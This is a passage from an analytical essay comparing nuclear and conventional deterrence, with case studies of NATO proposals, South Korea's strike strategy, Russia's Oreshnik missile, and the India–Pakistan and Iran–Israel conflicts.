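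Another problem is who would decide to fire. NATO policy requires all members to agree before anyone uses nuclear weapons on the alliance's behalf, but Poland or Estonia could fire its own conventional missiles into Russia without the nuclear powers' approval. This might draw those powers into a war they had not chosen. Desmaele and Cooper see an advantage in having more countries contribute to deterrence, but admit that it brings this risk.

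They also concede that attacking Russian territory might increase the risk of nuclear war, and suggest that future research could examine whether NATO should strike military sites in Belarus first. They accept that some critics may instead doubt that conventional strikes would harm Russia enough to deter a determined leader.

They answer this last doubt partly by noting that nuclear weapons would remain, so any attacker would have to consider that a war might spiral out of control. This is sensible, but it makes the plan less of a replacement than they claim. Earlier they argue that nuclear threats over limited stakes are hard to believe, and here they rely on the fear of nuclear war to strengthen a conventional threat that might be too weak alone. As with Sauer, the two claims are compatible if leaders mainly fear an accidental nuclear war. But if Russia never attacked, nobody could tell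 how much the conventional missiles had helped deter it.

In *NATO 3.0 cannot run on nuclear promises alone*, Majcin (2026) criticises the reverse trade, in which the United States would reduce its conventional role in Europe and offer stronger nuclear guarantees. He argues that one kind of deterrence cannot neatly replace the other because both belong to the same ladder of escalation. This criticism also applies to Desmaele and Cooper, but less strongly, because they keep the top of the ladder and remove only the middle.

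Keeping nuclear weapons in reserve makes conventional deterrence much easier, because conventional weapons then need to deter only smaller attacks, such as the seizure of a border district.

### The same idea in East Asia

Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, make a similar proposal for the United States and its Asian allies. These countries would build up precision missiles, missile defences and submarines, plan and exercise jointly with these forces, and leave American nuclear weapons as a backstop. But Seitz and Sukin expect the United States to keep a strong arsenal rather than a minimal reserve, and to retain the upper hand if a war turned nuclear.

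Seitz and Sukin worry mainly about how China interprets American nuclear policy. Until recently, China's arsenal was so vulnerable that, by one estimate, only one to three of its warheads would have reached the continental United States after an American first strike. China is now building many more missiles and silos. Seitz and Sukin think this buildup is at least partly an attempt to ensure that enough weapons would survive a first strike, and that more American nuclear weapons would encourage China to build still more.

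They also see a dangerous difference in how the two countries think about nuclear war. American planners tend to imagine escalation as a series of many steps, in which they could use one small weapon and stop. Chinese strategists tend to think nuclear war is easy to avoid but almost impossible to control once it starts. If the United States fired a single low-yield weapon as a warning, China might mistake it for the start of a general nuclear attack.

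Seitz and Sukin argue that conventional weapons would alarm China less because such weapons could not destroy its whole arsenal. They might hit some mobile missiles in their garrisons, but China could still retaliate with its missiles in silos. Seitz and Sukin quote a 2018 Chinese military report which found that American long-range precision strikes were limited in number and that suitable protection could reduce the damage. They also cite war games in which extra American conventional forces seemed likely to improve deterrence of China, but extra nuclear forces did not.

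Seitz and Sukin's argument is harder to sustain for North Korea. They count it as an advantage that conventional strikes could severely degrade the North's nuclear arsenal, and perhaps eliminate it, because this would limit the damage to South Korea. Yet they also argue that conventional weapons reassure China by being too weak to disarm it. Both claims can be true, since China's arsenal is much larger, but the same missiles can often reach both countries. Seitz and Sukin quote an officer in China's missile force who complained in 2010 that a South Korean cruise missile had far more range than deterring North Korea required.

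### South Korea's conventional threat to a nuclear neighbour

South Korea has gone further than any other country in trying to deter a nuclear-armed enemy with conventional weapons. *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, International Security, winter 2020–21) describes the country's three-part strategy. Kill Chain is a system for detecting an imminent North Korean missile launch and destroying the missiles first. A layered missile defence would try to intercept whatever Kill Chain missed. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, which the government announced in 2016, would answer an attack by striking the North's leaders and military headquarters. The first two parts are mainly denial and the third is punishment.

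The government planned to spend about $28 billion on such capabilities from 2020 to 2024, compared with about $7 billion in the plan for 2016 to 2020. The task is still very hard. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that the North has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. Since nobody could reliably tell which missiles carried nuclear warheads, South Korea would probably have to destroy all of them. The original plan allowed 30 minutes between detecting a launch and destroying the launcher, but in 2018 an American general said that the North could launch in about 12 minutes.

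Bowers and Hiim calculate how many air-launched cruise missiles South Korea could fire at once. It had 59 F-15K fighters. If 73 per cent were ready to fly, 43 aircraft carrying two missiles each could fire 86. South Korea also has many ground- and sea-launched missiles, and a news report claimed that its planned force could destroy 70 per cent of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within a day. That would be far too slow if the remaining launchers needed only minutes to fire.

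Bowers and Hiim still thought the strategy might deter Kim Jong Un. He could not be certain that a South Korean attack would fail, and if it succeeded, he might lose his arsenal or his life. Brodie made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. A threat to a dictator personally is one of the few conventional threats that he would consider as bad as a nuclear attack.

The threat to kill Kim also makes the strategy dangerous. If he expects to die early in a war, he has a reason to make sure that his forces would launch without him. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) calls this an entirely predictable response to the South's threats. Kim might also fear losing his weapons in a crisis and fire some of them at the South,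 while keeping his longer-range missiles to deter the United States from retaliating.

By 2024 Bowers and Hiim had become much more pessimistic. In August of that year North Korea celebrated the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable launchers to frontline units. Bowers and Hiim concluded that the South could not win the arms race, because the North could add nuclear missiles more easily than the South could add the means to find and destroy them. They still thought the South had built an excellent force for a conventional war. *South Korea's Conventional Forces Buildup*, a War on the Rocks reply to their earlier work, written by people who had helped develop deterrence policy as South Korean officers, argues that these forces make the peninsula more stable and play an essential part in the alliance with the United States.

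South Korea has continued to develop its conventional strike forces. In October 2023 its defence minister summed up the policy towards North Korean provocations as "Punish Immediately, Strongly, and Until the end". CSIS's *South Korea's Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma* criticises this line for leaving unclear how Seoul would control the escalation. The government then put its main strike and defence systems under a new Strategic Command. On 8 October 2026 it tested its first hypersonic glide vehicle, and President Lee Jae Myung inspected the Hyunmoo-5, a very heavy missile for destroying bunkers. The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026) reports that the government used the missile's name in a press statement for the first time.

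North Korea also kept firing missiles during 2026, from land, from warships and, by its own account, from a submarine, according to Yi (2026) in *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense*. Experts told Yi that data from the war in Ukraine may have made the missiles more accurate, though many of North Korea's claims are unverified. Honrada (2026), in *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall*, thinks South Korea's new weapons improve its ability to retaliate but have limited value against hardened sites and commanders already authorized to launch.

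It is hard to say how much of the North's build-up is a response to the South. The United States has threatened the North's leaders and weapons for much longer, and the North might have built the same arsenal anyway. But the South Korean case counts against one of the main arguments for the middle position, that strong conventional weapons make allies less interested in nuclear ones. After almost a decade of conventional build-up, polls have consistently found that over 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. Bowers and Hiim describe the conventional force as partly a hedge that would help South Korea get a bomb sooner, since the missiles could carry nuclear warheads. Bowers (2022), in *A nuclear future and the evolution of the military dynamic*, expects South Korea to go nuclear eventually.

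### Russia and the Oreshnik missile

Russia has combined nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence very differently. Its 2014 Military Doctrine introduced the term "non-nuclear deterrence" for political, military and technical measures to prevent aggression without nuclear weapons, and gave precision weapons a role in such deterrence. The doctrine also allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state.

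In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. President Vladimir Putin presented it as a reply to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets in Russia. A week later he said that several Oreshniks fired together would have a force comparable to a nuclear strike. In December he said that with enough of them Russia would have almost no need to use nuclear weapons.

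This sounds like Sauer's argument, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is greatly exaggerated. Putin gave the speed of the warheads as 2.5 to 3 kilometres per second. At 3 kilometres per second, a tonne of metal has about as much energy as a tonne of TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes. A hundred missiles that each delivered a tonne would release far less energy than one small nuclear weapon, although they could seriously damage a factory or a command post.

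Russian policy has not followed Putin's remark either. Two days before the first Oreshnik strike, he approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The 2014 doctrine required conventional aggression to threaten the state's existence, while the new one requires only a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia has added a lesser, conventional threat without reducing its nuclear one. Desmaele and Cooper want NATO to use missiles so that it needs nuclear threats less, whereas Russia has used both missiles and nuclear threats to frighten the same opponents.

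The Oreshnik also shows how the two kinds of weapon can be confused. It can carry nuclear warheads, and American officials said it was based on a Russian intercontinental missile. Russia warned the United States shortly before the first launch, through a channel for reducing nuclear risks. Without that warning, American officers would have seen a large ballistic missile rising from Russia and could not have known what it carried.

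### How a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one

Strategists call nuclear and conventional forces entangled when they share sites, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The physicist James Acton warned in 2018 that entanglement could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one by accident, because the systems that control nuclear weapons are vulnerable and often also serve conventional forces.

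In a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, American missiles might destroy a Chinese early-warning radar for a purely conventional purpose. The radar helps China track incoming missiles and aircraft, so destroying it would let more American weapons reach their targets.

The attack looks worse from Beijing, because the radar was also there to warn of a nuclear attack. Seitz and Sukin explain the fear that China would see the loss of the radar as preparation for a nuclear strike. An enemy planning such a strike would probably begin by destroying the radar, to clear a path for its bombers and slow China's response. China could not rely on an American denial, since the United States would deny planning a strike whether or not it was planning one.

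Meanwhile, China's leaders may now learn of a nuclear attack only when the first warheads explode. Because they have less warning, they might move their missiles out of garrison, put them on higher alert or allow local commanders to launch them. American satellites would detect some of this activity, and American officers might conclude that China was preparing to strike. If China's leaders thought they were about to lose their weapons, they might use a few to try to stop the war, or use many before losing them.

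An attack on a radar should cause more alarm the less likely it would be in a conventional war. Suppose China's leaders put the chance of an American nuclear strike at 2 per cent before the attack, and think America would hit the radar 90 per cent of the time if it were planning one. If they think America would hit it 45 per cent of the time when fighting only a conventional war, the attack raises their estimate to about 4 per cent. If they think it would do so only 5 per cent of the time, their estimate rises to about 27 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why states might be safer if they agreed in advance to leave certain radars alone, and why breaking that agreement would be so dangerous.

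In the earlier example based on Ellsberg's model, a 27 per cent risk of being attacked would justify striking first only if the strike could disarm the enemy. But a government can also panic because its own weapons are vulnerable, so a reserve is safer if both sides' nuclear forces can survive a first strike, and a small, vulnerable reserve could be the worst choice.

Dual-use missile brigades create a different problem, which the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge described in 2017. Some Chinese mobile missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. American forces hunting the conventional ones might destroy nuclear ones by mistake, reducing China's ability to retaliate. The danger with the radar is that China's leaders might misread American intentions, but losing nuclear weapons every day would increase the pressure to use the rest even if they understood those intentions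 perfectly.

Other specialists think these fears are exaggerated. Seitz and Sukin cite David Logan, who found that China had hardened its strategic communications against conventional attack and had silos and deep storage sites that would survive even deliberate strikes. They also cite Wu Riqiang, who found that China's conventional and nuclear missiles share sites less often than analysts had feared, and that the conventional and nuclear versions of some types look different. If this is right, China could lose a radar and several launchers and still be confident of retaliating, so it would have little reason to hurry.

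Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) recounts Ukraine's June 2025 attack on air bases with drones hidden in trucks. Russia did not respond to either with nuclear weapons, which is a reason to doubt that any attack on a nuclear-related target will automatically start a nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have mistaken its drones for the opening of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia would find the same attack by NATO much harder to interpret.

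Desmaele and Cooper try to avoid the danger by keeping Russia's strategic nuclear forces off the target list, and Seitz and Sukin would have the United States avoid launchers that can carry both kinds of warhead. Both are good ideas, but a state can separate conventional from nuclear forces only in its own arsenal. Russian bombers that fire conventional cruise missiles can also carry nuclear ones, so a NATO attack on their airfield would damage Russia's nuclear arsenal whatever NATO intended. Under its 2024 doctrine, Russia may also use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation, or if it has reliable information that a massed attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed its border. Russia might not act on these conditions, but Desmaele and Cooper's proposed missile campaign could easily meet them.

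### Why weaker states may keep their nuclear weapons

Sauer points out that removing nuclear weapons altogether would end this kind of confusion. The political scientists Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala have explained why the middle position may make that harder. In 2013 they criticised President Obama's plan for nuclear disarmament, which would have made the United States less dependent on nuclear weapons partly by giving a larger role to missile defences and advanced conventional weapons. America was furthest ahead in those areas, and its superiority would have mattered more in a world with fewer nuclear weapons, so Russia and China would have had good reason to reject the plan.

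NATO reasoned the same way in the 1950s. It thought matching the Soviet army would cost too much, so it relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Desmaele and Cooper note that the positions have since reversed. Russia no longer has a general conventional advantage over NATO, and it has a large stock of short-range nuclear weapons. The better NATO's conventional missiles become, the more useful that stock will look to Russian planners. NATO will then have to keep its own nuclear weapons to deter their use, so a reserve meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

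Supporters of substitution can reply that rivals have other reasons for their nuclear weapons. Seitz and Sukin observe that China was conventionally weaker than the United States for decades without treating nuclear weapons as a way to win battles. They think China is expanding its arsenal mainly to survive an American nuclear strike, so reducing the nuclear threat should help even if the conventional threat grows. They admit that North Korea uses nuclear weapons to offset American conventional strength, but believe it would keep building them anyway, largely for domestic reasons.

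The reply is more convincing for China than for North Korea. China has the money and industry to compete in conventional weapons, and Seitz and Sukin cite evidence that it already uses cyber and anti-satellite weapons to coerce opponents without nuclear threats. North Korea cannot compete in this way. Even if its domestic politics explain why it has a bomb, South Korea's missiles give it another reason to hide its launchers, build more of them and arrange for automatic retaliation.

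NATO and its allies could also choose conventional forces that worry a weaker state less. Short-range missiles, mines and air defences can stop an invasion without threatening the enemy's capital or nuclear bases. A weaker state facing these would need nuclear weapons less to protect itself, though it might still want them to support an attack. But NATO and its allies would have to give up many of the long-range strikes that Desmaele and Cooper want, and nearly all of The Strategist's disarming strike.

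## The case that conventional threats deter less reliably

Most sceptics accept that a government would fire a conventional missile more readily than a nuclear one, but they doubt that the missile would frighten an aggressor enough. They reject the claim, made in a Toda Peace Institute report, that hypersonic missiles and similar weapons have "deterrence characteristics comparable to nuclear weapons". They write about conventional deterrence in general rather than the 2024 proposal, but their objections apply to the proposal because it relies on many of the same weapons.

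### Contestable costs

A government planning an invasion may expect its victim to answer with several hundred missiles and still attack. It can hope to destroy many of the launchers before they fire and to shoot down many of the remaining missiles. It can also hope that its army and public will endure the damage, that engineers will repair it within weeks, or that the invasion will succeed before the damage matters. *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* (Wirtz, 2018) applies the political scientist Richard Harknett's term "contestable" to conventional threats, because the government being threatened can hope to block, absorb or repair the damage.

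The earlier example of a border district shows how little optimism it takes for conventional deterrence to fail. Conventional retaliation deterred the aggressor because it expected to lose 12 units and the district was worth only 10. If the aggressor believes that its air defences will prevent a quarter of the damage, the expected loss falls to 9 and it attacks. Deterrence then fails even if the aggressor is wrong about its air defences. The same mistake matters much less with nuclear weapons, because a country that intercepted a quarter of the warheads aimed at its cities would still lose its cities.

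Governments are hard to talk out of such hopes because conventional battles are difficult to predict. By the usual rules of thumb, an army should win if it outnumbers its enemy by 1.5 to 1 across a theatre, or by 3 to 1 along its main line of attack. But smaller armies sometimes win through better tactics, training or morale, and Wirtz thinks the two sides can find out who will win only by fighting. Before invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that he did not fear the United States, because Americans lacked the will to suffer 10,000 casualties a day. Japanese officials expected Washington to negotiate after Pearl Harbor.

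Nuclear weapons leave much less room for this kind of optimism. Half the people within five miles of a one-megaton airburst would die promptly from the blast. McNamara's planners defined assured destruction as the loss of 30 per cent of the Soviet population and 70 per cent of Soviet industry. They designed the American bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that each could do this alone after a Soviet first strike. Wirtz also draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that an attacker with nuclear weapons can devastate a country without first defeating its army.

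Mutually assured debilitation loses this advantage because it targets the armed forces, including the air defences and missile units meant to stop such an attack.

An aggressor may also decide that the prize is worth the punishment. Petersen (2016), in *The Perils of Conventional Deterrence by Punishment*, imagines that the US Navy sinks China's entire East Sea Fleet but China still takes Taiwan, which Beijing might count as a victory. Russia might likewise accept losing its Baltic Fleet, and even the destruction of Baltiysk's port, if it could install friendly governments in the Baltic states and divide NATO. The Strategist's proposal threatens much more than one fleet, but Petersen thought American conventional forces were probably too weak to punish Russia or China enough to make either give up its prize. He offers no calculation, and both sides' arsenals have changed since 2016.

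Petersen also doubts that conventional punishment is as believable as Sauer thinks. He asks whether the United States would really bomb Shanghai because China had seized the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan controls. Even conventional attacks on the Russian or Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear war, so a president might hesitate to order them. Petersen instead proposes denial, which means using aircraft, ships and submarines to prevent the aggressor from taking or holding the territory it wants. His argument counts against deep strikes on an opponent's homeland, which the disarming strike requires, but not against conventional deterrence as a whole.

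Wirtz concedes Sauer's point about nuclear threats when the stakes are small. He thinks conventional weapons suit denial better, and also suit punishment that continues until the aggressor gives way. If a state destroys one supply depot a day and promises to stop when the invader withdraws, a few misses matter little because more missiles will follow, and the invader can avoid further losses by leaving. Nuclear weapons have the advantage in a single act of retaliation after a disaster, when the victim may have lost most of its conventional forces. The proposal would use conventional weapons for this kind of retaliation, where Wirtz thinks they are weakest. A state that fires most of its missiles in the first few minutes to paralyse its enemy also has little left to threaten with if the enemy fights on.

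The usual doubt about a nuclear threat is whether the government would carry it out, while conventional threats often raise doubts about whether the government is able to. Stone (2014), writing about the use of conventional forces to stabilise weak states abroad, also attributes part of these forces' credibility problem to their technical limits.

### The hope of a quick victory

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that industrial states attack each other when they expect a short war with few losses, and hold back when they expect a long war with heavy losses. In a 2018 interview with *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, he recounted that Hitler wanted to attack France after Poland fell in September 1939, but his generals at first prevented it because they were not confident that they could win. Deterrence held through the winter, then failed because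 Hitler became convinced that a fast armoured attack would avoid a long war by making the French and British forces collapse. Germany knocked France out of the war in about six weeks.

*Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, adds that leaders fear unrest at home if a war fails or its losses are too great, so they are unlikely to start one unless they are somewhat confident of a quick and easy victory.

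If Mearsheimer is right, it is dangerous to base peace on the threat of a disarming strike, because a weapon that can paralyse an army within minutes is close to ideal for a government that hopes for a short war. The Strategist's answer is that the victim could do the same in return. Mearsheimer raised this question in the interview, about cyberattacks on the networks that armies depend on. He said he did not know whether such an attack would win the war for whichever side struck first, or whether the victim could still wreck the attacker's command system, which would strengthen deterrence. He also said he did not expect autonomous weapons and AI to make conventional deterrence more or less likely to work, but that was in 2018, and AI has advanced enormously since then.

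Some governments attack even when they think they will probably lose. Mearsheimer's classic cases are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's on Israel in 1973. In both, leaders disliked their political situation so much that they accepted poor military odds. Egypt pursued only limited aims. Mearsheimer considers this strategy unattractive because limited wars tend to grow, but he thinks that risk usually does not deter a government in a crisis. A threat to disable Egypt's army might not have changed the decision, since Egypt was already risking that army. But Sauer also cites Egypt's attack as an example of a nuclear power failing to deter its enemies.

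A further difficulty is that conventional weapons are useful for fighting wars. Brodie wrote early in the nuclear age that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and from then on must be to avert them. The American think tank CSBA observes in a report on the divide between nuclear and conventional arms that states could still use conventional arms to win wars and achieve political objectives after 1945. An opponent that sees a state building up conventional missiles therefore has more reason to suspect that the state means to use them.

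### From the fear of bombing to cyberattacks

John Arquilla, a theorist of cyber warfare, wrote in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that mutual assured destruction made deterrence robust, but that "mutual assured disruption" would probably be less stable. He thought so because leaders can more easily contemplate disrupting a country than destroying it, many states and private groups can afford cyber weapons, and attackers may be able to hide who they are. He also thought that victims would be unable to resist hitting back unless retaliation might bring an apocalypse.

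Crosston had drawn the opposite conclusion about cyber weapons. The reporter who covered Arquilla's article for Vice also thought the article went too far, noting that the United States was carefully weighing its response to recent Chinese hacking. That caution is weak evidence for either side, because a government can delay its response for many reasons other than fear.

Arquilla compares cyber weapons with bomber aircraft before 1945, as CSBA does in a study of cyber warfare. The comparison suits the 2024 proposal even better, because the proposal includes missiles and drones that cause physical damage.

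In the 1930s Britain and Germany could each bomb the other's cities without first defeating its army, and nobody knew how bad the damage would be. In 1937 British officials estimated that sixty days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people. Harold Macmillan, later prime minister, recalled that people "thought of air warfare in 1938 rather as people think of nuclear warfare today". This fear helped persuade Britain to abandon Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, so a conventional threat did deter a great power, but from opposing an aggressor.

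It did not deter Britain for long. Britain declared war on Germany a year later, and at first the two countries largely avoided bombing each other's cities, perhaps partly because each feared retaliation. This restraint broke down in 1940, when Germany attacked British cities even though Britain had its own bombers and Fighter Command, a defence network that used radar to direct fighters towards incoming aircraft. Fighter Command won the Battle of Britain but, as Communications of the ACM points out, had not deterred the Luftwaffe from attacking. E. B. Ashmore, a retired British air defence commander, had predicted in 1929 that threats of retaliation would fail and that two nations would end up "hammering away at each other's capital".

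Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Officials had feared ten times as many deaths in the first two months alone. The threat of bombing had deterred Britain most when people greatly overestimated it. Mutually assured debilitation might likewise frighten governments only until the first war in which an army survived the attack and kept fighting. Nuclear deterrence is much less exposed to this problem, because Hiroshima and many later tests have already shown what the weapons can do.

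### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two countries dispute how many. Over the next three days each attacked the other's military bases with drones and missiles, and on 10 May they agreed to a ceasefire.

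Each country could damage the other's runways, radars and aircraft, but neither could disable most of the other's armed forces. Each also had roughly 170 nuclear warheads. India had retaliated across the border after militant attacks in 2016 and 2019, so its threat of another conventional strike was credible, but it did not prevent the killings. Pakistan's threat to answer an Indian attack with conventional force was also credible, but India attacked anyway, and Pakistan retaliated.

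Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, but they may have helped keep it short. Kritik Bakis argues that fear of nuclear escalation pushes outsiders to intervene, as the United States did and as China claims to have done. India and Pakistan have also agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and exchange lists of them every New Year's Day. How much nuclear weapons helped is unclear, because India described its first strikes as limited and may never have wanted a longer war. Sceptics of conventional deterrence cannot show that the crisis would have become a major war without nuclear weapons, but supporters have no stronger evidence that conventional threats led to the ceasefire.

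### Iran, Israel and the United States

In April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed several senior officers. Iran promised to punish Israel and fired more than 300 drones and missiles at it. Israel said it and its partners had intercepted 99 per cent of them. In October Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, some of which hit an Israeli air base, and Israel responded by attacking Iranian air defences and missile factories. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally whose rockets had been one of Iran's main means of retaliation.

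In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, and the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in return and killed about 30 people in Israel. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, killing Iranian leaders and destroying much of the country's military infrastructure. Iran hit American bases in the Gulf, where its missiles struck five refuelling tankers and destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft, leaving the US Air Force with only 15 E-3s. In March Iran also fired at Dimona, the site of Israel's plutonium reactor.

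The two sides' abilities were very unequal. Israel and the United States could kill Iran's commanders and destroy air defences and launchers across the country, while Iran could hit cities, bases and parked aircraft with the missiles that got through. Iran had long threatened to retaliate against both countries, and it had kept its word in 2024, so neither had much reason to think it was bluffing. Its threat still failed to deter attacks on two occasions. Israel's threats did not deter Iran from firing in 2024 either.

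This war is the best recent example of contestable costs. By June 2025 Israel had seen how well its defences worked, had weakened Iran's main ally and could attack launchers before they fired. Its leaders therefore had good reason to think Israel could bear Iran's retaliation, though this alone doesn't show how much these things affected their decision. The war is also awkward for Sauer's emphasis on credibility, because Israel could believe that Iran would retaliate and still decide that the retaliation was not bad enough to deter it.

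Iran could still strike back after losing leaders and military sites, which supports The Strategist's proposal by showing that conventional weapons can give a state some second-strike capability even against much stronger opponents. The damage from conventional attacks may also become harder to prevent. Kritik Bakis notes that cheap drones and missiles are forcing Israel to spend heavily on interceptors and look for cheaper ones. If attackers can keep adding drones for less than defenders spend to shoot them down, defenders will have less reason to rely on interception.

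### Whether nuclear deterrence did any better

Supporters of replacement can reply, as Sauer does with earlier wars, that most of these opponents had nuclear weapons. Iran attacked both the United States and Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakis treats these wars and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers as evidence that enemies are calling nuclear powers' bluff. After the attack on its bombers, Russia fired 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv but made no new nuclear threats. Israel did not threaten to use nuclear weapons even after Iran fired at Dimona.

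The reply is a strong argument against the claim that nuclear weapons prevent all attacks, but few careful sceptics make that claim. Wirtz cites the historian Avner Cohen's four conditions under which Israel might use nuclear weapons: an invasion reaching its cities, the destruction of its air force, massive conventional bombing of its civilians, or an attack on its cities with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iran's attacks arguably came closest to the bombing condition, but Israeli defences kept deaths far below what would threaten the country's survival. If these are Israel's limits, its nuclear weapons were never meant to deter the kind of attack Iran made.

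Israel also had the strongest conventional forces in the region, and they failed to deter the same attacks. In *The Crumbling Edifice of Conventional Deterrence*, published in The National Interest, the political scientist Stephen Cimbala blames the Hamas attack of October 2023 on a failure of Israeli conventional deterrence. Writing before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, he argues that a nuclear arsenal is of little use to a state that cannot deter or win conventional wars. This is a reason to have both kinds of weapon.

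According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), nuclear powers have often made conventional threats in crises with nuclear rivals. During the Berlin crises, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned an American visitor that if the United States sent one division to Germany, the Soviet Union would answer with two. This was probably more believable than a threat to answer one division with nuclear weapons. The example supports Sauer's view that conventional threats are useful in a limited dispute, though the fear of nuclear war may have made Khrushchev's warning more frightening.

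Nuclear deterrence has a better record against the largest wars. Russia has attacked Western weapons once they entered Ukraine but has avoided striking NATO territory, and NATO has increased its aid in careful steps. Leah and Lowther (2017), in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace*, argue that a world without nuclear weapons would be less stable. They quote Randall Forsberg, a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons, who conceded that the weapons' main role had always been to deter conventional war among the big powers. They also point out that states used ballistic missiles with conventional warheads in at least six conflicts between 1973 and 2003, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The missile count shows that governments will fire conventional missiles, which Sauer considers an advantage, so it supports their argument less than they suggest. Forsberg's concession is a stronger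 objection to replacing nuclear weapons, because any replacement would also have to deter war among the big powers.

### Why a list of wars cannot settle the question

Failures of deterrence are easier to see than successes, which usually leave little trace. If a government considers an invasion and decides against it, there may be no crisis, no public threat and no surviving record of the decision. Historians who study only wars will therefore find many failures of conventional deterrence, however often it works.

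Suppose that governments facing only conventional threats consider attacking 200 times and do so 10 times, while governments facing nuclear threats consider attacking 20 times and do so twice. A historian who counts wars will find five failures of conventional deterrence for every failure of nuclear deterrence, yet the conventional threats failed 5 per cent of the time and the nuclear threats 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real rates could easily be the reverse. A very strong deterrent might even stop governments from considering an attack at all, so the 220 cases would leave out its greatest successes. Herzog complains that supporters of nuclear deterrence count wars that never happened as evidence for it, but leaving those wars out can also distort the comparison.

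The cases also involve unusually bitter rivals, which makes deterrence look worse. Iran and Israel had been enemies for decades, and India and Pakistan had fought several wars. Mearsheimer told Strategic Studies Quarterly that nothing in the previous twenty years had changed his view that states unhappy with the existing order are hard to deter, because they keep looking for a way to use force. A threat that failed in these cases might work between states with less to fight about.

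None of these pairs met the conditions for mutually assured debilitation. Britain and Germany could bomb cities in 1940, but they could not quickly disable each other's armed forces. India and Pakistan could not do so in 2025 either, and both had nuclear weapons in reserve. Israel and the United States came much closer to disabling Iran's forces, but Iran could not do anything similar to them. These wars show that leaders often accept conventional retaliation they know is coming, but not what leaders would do if they expected to lose most of their armed forces within hours, however well their own attack went. Sceptics can reasonably answer that no two states have ever been in that position, so there is even less evidence for The Strategist's confidence than for their own view.

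### When states give up their weapons

*Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) argues from the history of disarmament that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never weapons they still valued. Its examples of replaced weapons include crossbows, cavalry, zeppelins, dreadnoughts and offensive biological weapons. Disarmament is much easier once a new weapon does the old one's job better and makes it obsolete.

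The rule is plausible but hard to test, because once a state has given up a weapon, observers can easily conclude that the state no longer valued it. A state can also stop needing a weapon without replacing it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, as the threats that had led it to build them receded, and did not replace them with another weapon.

Williams thinks nuclear disarmament by replacement is possible and lists advanced conventional weapons among the candidates, which offers supporters of mutually assured debilitation some encouragement. These weapons might take over deterrence, provide the prestige that now comes with nuclear weapons, and destroy deeply buried targets. But she also lists synthetic biological agents and a weapon that a "helpful" AI agent might develop. She warns that the replacements could be more usable and less humane than nuclear weapons, and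 increasingly outside human control, so a world without nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than the present one.

These dangers do not apply equally to every candidate. A precise missile aimed at an empty airfield is far more humane than a nuclear warhead, but an engineered disease might be worse than the warhead. Conventional missiles are more usable than nuclear weapons, and experiments on people's willingness to use force can help show whether that matters. Loss of human control is an especially serious concern for The Strategist's proposal, because commanders may have little chance to check decisions that AI makes within minutes.

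Williams wants governments to start managing these risks before any replacement arrives, partly through talks among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises and partly with the companies that build the technology. Her rule is also hard to satisfy, because nuclear powers would have to conclude that conventional weapons already served the purpose of nuclear ones well enough. A government that accepted Wirtz's argument would not conclude this about attacks that threatened its survival.

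## How much damage could such strikes do?

Whether a government could trust conventional weapons with its survival depends partly on how much of a rival's military they could disable, and for how long. The Strategist describes a scenario in which AI-guided drones and missiles do this within minutes, but gives no figures. The evidence comes from recent wars and from studies of particular kinds of target.

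*The strategic-level effects of long-range strike weapons* (Hoffmann, 2024) sorts long-range strikes by purpose. Counter-population attacks hurt civilians to make their government give in. Strategic interdiction destroys the factories, fuel supplies and railways behind an army. Counter-leadership attacks kill commanders or cut their links to their forces. Counterforce attacks destroy most of an army's equipment, or break a few vital parts, such as sensors and command links, so that the rest cannot function.

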